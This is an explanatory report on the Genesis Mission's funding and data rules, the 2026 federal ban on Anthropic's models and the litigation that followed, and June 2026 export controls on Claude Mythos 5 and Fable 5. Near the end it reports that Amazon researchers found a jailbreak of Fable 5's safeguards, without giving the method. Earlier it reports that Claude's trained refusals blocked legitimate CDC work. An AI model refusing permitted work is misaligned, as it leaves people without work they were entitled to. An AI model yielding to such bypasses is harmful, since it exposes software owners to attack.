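A company in a project does not have to take Department of Energy (DOE) money, but it has to contribute ideas. DOE's funding call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), envisages that a project's companies could together receive up to 20% of the requested budget. A company that receives funding must cover at least 20% of its own research costs, or half the cost of a demonstration. Suppose a team asks DOE for $5 million a year. Its companies could get about $1 million. If one company received all of that for research,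 its part of the work would have to cost at least $1.25 million, and it would provide the remaining $250,000 in cash, staff time or services.

This limits how much public money a company can collect but also gives companies some power over academics, because a biologist with a good idea and a willing laboratory cannot apply for a large project until a company agrees to join.

According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 federal agencies will use the DOE platform and contribute datasets, facilities and research awards. A medical researcher might therefore eventually get access through a health agency without joining a DOE team.

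A foreign university can join a team if the applicants show that it has skills or resources that no potential American partner has. The rules are looser for individual investigators, who do not have to be US citizens or permanent residents as long as they may legally work where they are. An Indian citizen with a permanent post at an Ohio university could therefore lead a Genesis project, but would need NNSA approval to see MCNP's source code.

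The rules could soon become stricter. In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill with an amendment that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of every DOE laboratory. The bill still had to pass the Senate, which could change it.

The order requires the White House to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally only "to the extent appropriate", and by December 2025 DOE had not decided what role allies would play. A month later, Gil said in El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026) that "America first" did not mean America alone. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that DOE agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan in June 2026. It is not clear which parts of the platform Japanese scientists will be able to use.

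The order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that include access to the platform. DOE has started a four-year doctoral fellowship for US graduate students (US Black Engineer, *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*, 2026). It is a pilot, so few students are likely to benefit at first.

### The consortium and the $2.4 billion in credits

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organise cooperation with the private sector. RTI International (2026), the research institute that runs it, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its members. The consortium had about 40 members in July, when it opened to universities, and about 70 by November.

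A team can win a funding award without joining the consortium, and winning one does not make it a member. The consortium will also help non-members find partners, which could help a university group that has no industry contacts.

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion to the consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The remaining $700 million comes from the other eight partners, which include Google and, despite its dispute with the government, Anthropic.

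The companies are providing AI tools and computing credits rather than cash. A credit lets a scientist use a certain amount of a company's computing or send a certain number of requests to its models. Credits cannot pay a student's salary or buy a microscope, and they can normally be spent only on that company's own products.

Companies also usually value credits at their selling price. If a company charged $1 for computing that cost it 50 cents to provide, $200 million in credits would cost it $100 million, or less if scientists left some unused. The actual cost of the $2.4 billion is not public. The credits are still worth the full amount to a scientist who would otherwise have paid full price.

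The October figure probably includes earlier pledges. In July DOE had announced more than $800 million from its partners, including $40 million from Google in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for models. By late November DOE gave the total as $2.5 billion, but it would have been at least $3.2 billion if the July and October sums had been separate.

### What the different totals count

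News reports have linked several other sums to the Genesis Mission. These sums cover different things and partly overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Sum | Announced | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | December 2025 | DOE awards for computing, datasets and AI models, mostly at its laboratories |
| $293 million | March 2026 | DOE money available for the research teams |
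| More than $250 million | July 2026 | DOE awards to the first 278 teams |
| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| $2.4 billion | October 2026 | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |
| $159 million | October 2026 | DOE awards to 12 more large teams |

The $320 million went to the American Science Cloud, which provides computing and data, and to a consortium that builds AI models for science. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Clare Zhang, 2025) reports that the consortium's funding includes $30 million for Argonne. The $293 million is for scientists who want to apply AI to a research problem.

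The July and October team awards total more than $409 million, already exceeding the $293 million. This is probably because large projects run for three years and the announcements count all three, while DOE has money only for the first part. According to DOE's guidance, funding in later years depends on Congress. The 12 October projects, listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), average about $13 million each.

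The $5 billion is the least certain figure. It covers research awards and funding opportunities, and the announcement also lists datasets and facilities among the agencies' contributions. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not passed when the department announced the plan. The total may also include research that the agencies would have funded anyway.

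The administration asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for DOE's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress have so far refused. A Senate draft from November would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work.

### What companies gain, and the rules on laboratory data

A company that donates credits gets to have its engineers work with scientists who can spot a model's subtle mistakes, and this feedback is hard to buy. Students and researchers who learn to use the company's models may also become paying customers, although the Model Access Gateway weakens this advantage by making it easy to switch models.

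The laboratories' data may be even more valuable. The order calls the federal government's scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, and many experimental records have never been on the public web. The order provides for training scientific models on these data. It neither permits nor forbids a company to train its own commercial models on them, leaving that question to the agreements on data use and model sharing.

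If an agreement allowed data to be used only for the project, a team could put the data in prompts and probably fine-tune its own copy of a model on the data. The company could not use the data to train its next general model, which it sells to everyone. Training the general model on the data would benefit the company most and would also be the hardest use to undo.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* shows that terms can vary between teams. Each team's agreement combines a funding contract with one of two sets of patent terms and either "open" or "proprietary" data rights. The package also includes a separate data use agreement, so an award alone does not determine what a partner may do with laboratory data. Proprietary terms may attract companies that fear giving results to competitors, but they could also prevent other scientists from checking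 the work.

"Other transaction" agreements fall outside the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) warns companies that DOE can use this freedom to claim significant rights over new intellectual property. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) says that usually teams own their inventions and the government gets the right to use them.

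The laboratories normally follow the data rules in their own operating contracts. In July 2026, DOE added a clause on data rights for Genesis projects to at least two of those contracts. The version in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) applies only to work under the Genesis funding call and requires the laboratory to pass the same terms on to its partners.

### Objections, and Gil's replies

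Some scientists object that Genesis takes money from other research. According to David Almeida (2026), nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that DOE would cut their programme budgets for 2026 by about a third, even though Congress had kept the department's science funding roughly steady. Almeida wrote this on the blog of a company that sells grant-application software, so his figure needs confirmation.

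There is better evidence for the general complaint. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, traces most of the $320 million and the $293 million to DOE's regular budget or the laboratories' own research funds, and some to a 2025 law that gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research. The $613 million total equals nearly 8% of the Office of Science's annual budget of around $8 billion. The office actually contributed a smaller share of its budget, since other parts of DOE also contributed and the money spans more than one year. But even a few per cent could badly hurt one or two fields if most of it came from them.

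Clare Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejects the claim that his office is diverting research funds. He had said earlier that DOE was asking particle physicists to consider what AI meant for their discipline, not telling them to "do AI." The Office of Science's funding reached $8.4 billion in 2026. None of this shows that nuclear physics kept its money, because the total budget can grow while one field's funding falls. DOE could settle the matter by publishing how much each field received before and after Genesis began.

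Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the team awards but noted that the president had also proposed a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The cut would reduce the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Gil has asked Congress for more money and for a law that would make the Genesis Mission permanent, but neither would replace what the NSF does.

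The programme may also favour large technology companies, because they supply the models, computers and credits, and large projects cannot go ahead without a private partner. Scientists who build their work around one company's free credits may have to pay its prices once the credits run out. Gil responds that the programme was always meant to include universities and philanthropies as well as industry. DOE also needs the companies' AI supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

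Some of the evidence supports him. The companies leading projects include some that seem new to federal funding, and in August DOE launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which could give scientists an alternative to commercial models. But only a few companies can build frontier models or the chips that run them, so some dependence on them is unavoidable. DOE could reduce the risk by making sure the platform's data and tools work equally well with any model.

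Scientists outside the programme have the strongest complaint, because more than 94% of proposals fail and most applicants therefore don't get the access that comes with an award. The platform's technical director, Brian Spears, said it "levels the playing field", but he was referring to participating institutions. Gil told an audience in February that "everybody's invited, everybody can participate", and in November he spoke of serving all scientists and engineers in the United States. He has also promised more funding rounds. Although the competition is open, DOE does not seem to have announced a date by which any qualified researcher could sign up for the platform without winning an award.

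### The National AI Research Resource as another route

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers academics computing without requiring them to partner with a company or a national laboratory. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies, including DOE, and with companies that donated computing and access to models. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a description of their project, and reviewers allocate computing time or credits.

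NAIRR and Genesis suit different kinds of work. A mathematician studying why language models make certain errors needs computing time but not a particle accelerator, and the project may not fit any of DOE's 33 challenges, so NAIRR is better suited to it. Genesis suits a team that wants an agent to choose alloys, simulate them and test samples in a robotic laboratory, because that work needs equipment and data that DOE controls. Neither programme automatically gives academics the right to use export-controlled codes.

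DOE and the NSF also differ in who sets the priorities. At DOE, the secretary draws up the list of challenges, the White House helps expand it, and applicants propose work that fits. The NSF has traditionally let scientists propose their own questions and had other scientists judge the proposals. This gives academics more freedom, but not the laboratories' data or billions of dollars in company credits.

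NAIRR's weakness is its dependence on the NSF. If Congress approved a cut close to the proposed 55%, the agency would find it hard to expand the programme. More academics would then have to seek computing through Genesis, and those with ideas outside DOE's challenges could have only the computing their own universities can afford.

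## The 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models and its effect on the laboratories

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. DOE had no public quarrel with the company, and some of its laboratories had made Claude available to all their staff. Within days, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

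### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

The military had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

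Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

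The Pentagon replied that the law already banned mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so a supplier did not need to add contract terms. In CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He also feared that the company would have a say in operations. He later told the court that, in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

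Salem, citing the Washington Post, reports that the argument reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile aimed at the United States. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so having to phone a supplier first would be a serious problem.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats were inconsistent, since the government would have no reason to force the supply of a model it considered too dangerous to use. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and Trump announced his order the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth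 announced the supply chain label soon afterwards. Anthropic is the first American company to receive it.

### Where the laboratories used Claude

Livermore was probably the largest user of Claude in DOE. FedScoop reported that Anthropic had opened the enterprise version to the whole staff after a pilot and an event that introduced thousands of scientists to it. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* puts the laboratory's staff at nearly 10,000 and lists Lawrence Berkeley as another site with access. Idaho National Laboratory was trying Claude for coding. The number of regular Claude users at these laboratories is not public.

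Trump's post told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use but also gave six months to "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. DOE could have read the six-month period as allowing it to stop gradually. Because contractors run the laboratories, the order affected most laboratory staff only through DOE's instructions.

On 2 March, without waiting six months, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used an Anthropic model, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. At Berkeley, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (Van Every, 2026) directed staff on 3 March to new information on using Claude "in light of recent federal direction". On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses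 civilian reactors, had already refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

### What came of DOE's review

DOE does not seem to have published any result of its review. The review was superseded on 26 March, when a federal judge suspended the president's order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. Her injunction took effect a week later, so the order was in force for 34 days. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which DOE posted on its website, prohibited DOE and the other agencies in the lawsuit from carrying out the president's order or leaving in place any instruction based on it.

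The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, had removed Claude from its catalogue in February. After the injunction, it announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products. Livermore and Berkeley do not seem to have made similar public announcements, so it is unclear when their staff regained access to Claude, or whether all users had lost it. Radha and colleagues, at Los Alamos and NVIDIA, included Claude Sonnet 5 in their 2026 test of fusion knowledge, so some scientists at a weapons laboratory may have had access again, although the team's NVIDIA members could have run that part of the test.

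The joint nuclear testing probably stopped in March, because the NNSA's stop-work orders went to Anthropic itself, but the court's ruling does not list the contracts involved. The injunction allowed the NNSA to resume the tests but did not require it to, and neither side has announced that testing resumed.

The spring pause came at a bad time. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed several agencies on the model before releasing it outside the company. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA's weapons experts had a chance to test it.

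### What it costs to switch models

No laboratory has published the cost of the interruption, but reports from other agencies give some idea. Licences were probably a small part of it, because Anthropic had offered Claude to agencies for $1 each for a year, though Livermore may have paid a different price.

The greater loss is staff time. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the State Department replaced the model behind its internal chatbot and told employees who had built their own assistants on Claude to move them by 6 March, a week after the order. A source told the publication that the Claude version had been trained on more recent data. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes a Food and Drug Administration employee who expected the decision to "wipe out 18 months of efforts". This was one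 person's fear at the start of the ban, and the injunction came within weeks, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

Changing the model inside an agent that runs simulations takes longer than changing a chatbot used to summarise papers, which a scientist can do in an afternoon. In a system like MADA, the connections to the simulation codes would still work because they use an open standard. But the team has written its prompts, limits and approval steps around the mistakes of particular models. A new model makes different mistakes, some of which produce no error message, so the team has to repeat its tests before it can trust the results.

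Replacing a model used for classified work also requires security approvals. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance. A replacement supplier that already has a clearance avoids that delay, but its model still needs testing on each system. The Pentagon itself had still not finished switching by September, which suggests how long the whole change takes.

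If the NNSA changed suppliers, its experts could reuse their questions and risk indicators with another company. But their two years of results on how Claude answers would be much less useful, because they could no longer use them as a baseline for judging whether each new version of the same model had become more dangerous.

Trade associations told the court that their members did not know how to treat products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models, and a laboratory could have the same difficulty with a simulation code that Claude had helped write. The NNSA's instruction covered work where a model "is being used", so it probably did not apply to routines Claude had already written. If DOE had wanted those removed too, programmers might not have been able to find them all.

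Trump's order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, wherever the model ran, so having the weights on its own computers would not have spared a laboratory any of this. The only real protection against such an order is a second supplier whose model the laboratory has already tested.

### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to exclude it. The table shows the main decisions.

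| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspended the president's order and the Pentagon's label under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | DOE, the Pentagon and other agencies |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend a second label, under a 2018 supply chain law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors |
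| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled the president's order and the first label unlawful | DOE, the Pentagon and other agencies |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second label by two votes to one | The Pentagon and its contractors |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk, which involves an adversary who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon had justified the label in a four-page memo, written after Hegseth announced it, in which it complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close"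 to a deal.

The technical evidence also favoured the company. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off after delivery, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon then argued that the company could secretly "poison" future versions. Any supplier that delivers new weights to a classified machine could in principle do the same, including OpenAI at Los Alamos. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

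DOE was one of the agencies Lin ruled against. Federal law lets an agency impose a sanction only if it has legal authority, and Lin ruled that orders based on an unconstitutional directive had none. The agencies had called their decisions "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models", but she rejected this because they had tied those decisions to the president's post. She did not accept Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his powers under the Constitution.

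In April, the judges in the Washington case refused to suspend the second label. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges rejected Anthropic's petitions in September, and on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November.

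Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

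The two courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, while the older one requires an adversary, so the Pentagon had less to prove in Washington. The courts also disagreed about the facts, since Lin found a public punishment for speech and the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute.

Claude's refusals matter in both accounts. Lin discusses one case, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and she found no sign of malice or negligence. A laboratory that studies pathogens or plutonium could easily have the same problem. Such refusals are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but they are weak evidence of sabotage, since the company had publicly described its safeguards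 and helped the CDC get around them.

### Which rulings bind DOE

The August ruling bars DOE from carrying out the president's February order, but it does not require DOE to keep using Claude. The department can still end a contract for reasons other than the order, such as finding a cheaper or better model or no longer wanting the terms.

The September decision does not bind DOE in the same way, because it concerns Hegseth's finding about the Pentagon's own systems and contractors. DOE would presumably have to make its own finding to exclude Anthropic on similar grounds, and no such finding seems to be public.

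Livermore has partners in the Defense Department, and the Pentagon's label also applies to Pentagon contractors. A Livermore scientist might therefore be free to use Claude on a DOE climate project but not on an explosives project for the Pentagon.

Hegseth's original announcement would have had a much wider effect. It would have barred any company that did business with the military from having commercial dealings with Anthropic. This would have covered Amazon, which hosts classified clouds for both the Pentagon and the NNSA, and Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia. The Pentagon's formal letter a few days later was narrower, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for the broader ban.

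DOE's position could change. The government appealed the March injunction, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists that appeal as still open in October. Lin's ruling against DOE depends on her finding that the president's order was unconstitutional. If the appeals court for California agreed with the Washington judges that the dispute was about a contract and not about speech, it could overturn much of her ruling. But the Washington judges accepted a reason specific to the Pentagon, which had asked Anthropic for a contract term and been refused. Nothing in the public record suggests that DOE asked for one.

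### How Anthropic could join the Genesis Mission in October

On 8 October, 13 days after the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, the White House named Anthropic among the companies contributing to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Five days later, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its ruling. The administration was defending the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while accepting the company's help in another department.

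The rulings made this possible because Lin had set aside the order against using Anthropic at DOE, which leads the Genesis Mission. It may also have helped that the consortium's partners were donating credits and tools, since the supply chain laws regulate what the government buys. But DOE has not explained its legal reasoning and may simply have wanted the models.

The government had never completely stopped working with Anthropic. In April, company executives and White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Newsday reported that the administration had also lifted a separate weekslong restriction on two newer Claude models.

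If the Pentagon's label covers the Genesis projects it plans to fund, the platform would have to offer Claude to some scientists and withhold it from others, depending on who funds their work.

### Whether a vendor's terms can bind a weapons laboratory

A usage policy is part of a contract, so it binds a laboratory that agrees to it. Laboratories already work under similar limits. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos provides for the company to review how scientists use its models, and an MCNP licence restricts each user to a stated purpose. A laboratory can refuse a supplier's terms, but it may then have to do without the model.

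Enforcing the terms is much harder. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the Pentagon's usage policy and could not directly see how the military used Claude. On a classified network, a company would probably learn of a breach only if the laboratory admitted it or somebody leaked it. Refusals trained into a model are harder to avoid, but they can obstruct legitimate work, as the CDC found.

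The two disputed limits, on spying on Americans and on letting a machine choose a target, would hardly affect a weapons designer, because calculating how a warhead implodes involves neither. Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy, which has more restrictions than the Pentagon's, could matter more at Livermore, but which terms apply there is not public.

The case for letting suppliers set limits is strongest when those limits concern reliability. A company that has trained and tested a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. A laboratory can test this itself, and the parties can agree to drop the limit when the model improves. A limit on surveillance is different because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do even if the model works perfectly. Congress could settle that question for every supplier at once, while a company's policy protects only people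 affected by its own product, and a new chief executive can change that policy.

The Pentagon accepted similar limits in its agreement with OpenAI, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic mainly disagreed over who would make the final decision if the law or policy changed, or if they interpreted either one differently.

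### Whether the government may punish a vendor for its terms

The courts agree that the Pentagon may buy its AI from another company. An agency that needs a model for every lawful purpose can reasonably reject one whose supplier rules out some lawful uses, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It is harder to decide whether the government may also label Anthropic a security risk and cut it off from agencies that were satisfied with its terms.

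For the laboratories, Lin's reasoning is more convincing than that of the Washington majority, which held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks of a new technology. Judges are poorly placed to tell a general which software to trust in a war, and a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that disputes how the military uses its product. These arguments apply to the Pentagon's own systems, but they do not justify taking a coding assistant away from a biologist at Berkeley because of a dispute over autonomous weapons.

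A ban like this could also make suppliers less honest with the laboratories. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the risks of frontier models. A laboratory that runs such a model near nuclear secrets needs the model's developer to disclose what it does badly. Since February 2026, developers have had some reason not to disclose a weakness if doing so could look like telling the government what to do.

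## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign citizen use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. The February order had covered only the government's own use of Claude, but the June controls also affected companies, universities and foreign governments. For the two months before the June controls, Anthropic had decided who could use its strongest model.

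### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*, testers used it to find critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers could uncover, and the company's leaders worried that it could threaten national security. Such a model can help a program's owner repair a flaw or help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their systems before attackers had a similar model.

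The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security firm CrowdStrike. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports Anthropic's claim that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, but that count doesn't show how many have been fixed. Anthropic later expanded the programme to more than 15 countries. TechSpot says Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, while Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gives roughly 150 as the total.

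Federal agencies wanted the model too. The Treasury hoped to use it to find flaws in its own software, and DOE cited the need to protect the electric grid. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House budget office, e-mailed Cabinet departments that his office was preparing safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He did not promise access, give a date or explain the modification. A version that only added records of each user's requests would have been nearly as useful to the agencies, but one that refused to write attack code would have been much less useful for testing defences.

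The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, was using the model by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose role is more clearly defensive because it helps to protect civilian networks, got full access only in June and still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). It is not publicly known whether DOE or any of its laboratories got the model.

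Limiting a model to a short list of users doesn't guarantee control over who uses it. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos through a contractor. The entry is machine-written and needs confirmation, but the risk is plausible because each partner has its own staff, suppliers and passwords.

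### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it says share the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including one meant to stop people from using it to find software vulnerabilities. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

This design lets scientists and businesses use a frontier model for ordinary tasks without giving all of them access to its hacking capabilities. But it depends on the safeguards, because a jailbreak (a way around them) could make the public version more like the restricted one.

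Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found such a method for Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

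The company also objected to the standard, arguing in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but it does not show how dangerous this bypass was. A jailbreak that reveals a minor bug is much less serious than one that lets a beginner attack a power station.

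### What the letter required and whom it affected

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including "deemed exports" to foreign citizens inside the United States. News Times (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and demanded an "individually-validated license", which requires Commerce to approve a specific application. The rule applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

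Lutnick's later letter refers to the "Covered Models", which apparently means only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The term is easy to confuse with "covered frontier models" in an executive order of 2 June, which officials were to identify using a classified set of tests. They had 60 days to develop the tests, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The June export controls named two products instead of setting a capability threshold, so another company could not test its own model to find out whether it needed a licence.

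American citizens did not need a licence, but they also lost access because Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice. An online service usually knows a customer's e-mail address and payment card, but not their citizenship, and often it does not know who is making a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools and agents may send requests to a controlled model on behalf of many employees. At a university, for example, a shared chatbot connected to Fable 5 could have given a foreign student access through an American administrator's account.

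### How Commerce applied export law to a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods and technology. It can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular transaction needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China.

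Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

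Neither fit well. BIS had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences worldwide. A bank's security engineer in London therefore needed a licence, as did an intelligence officer in Beijing, though Commerce might have treated their applications very differently.

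The biggest change was to remote use, in which the weights never leave the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the bureau lacked that power. With MCNP, by contrast, remote access through RSICC's secure server is the safer alternative for people who are not allowed to have a copy.

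On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the controls. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the law's interagency and public notice process, what tests it had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

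Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, challenged the controls in court, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks, apparently before any court had decided whether remote use of a model counts as an export. BIS could therefore try the same approach again.

### Three accounts of the danger

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. News Times notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Officials and news reports gave several further explanations, which call for different remedies.

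The jailbreak was a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could fix it or take Fable 5 offline, but restricting access by nationality would not solve the problem, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. A nationality rule also would not reliably keep out a foreign intelligence officer who had stolen an American's password.

A second explanation concerned China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If this was the main concern, Commerce could have required a licence for that company or asked Anthropic to remove it from the programme, without stopping a German scientist from using Fable 5.

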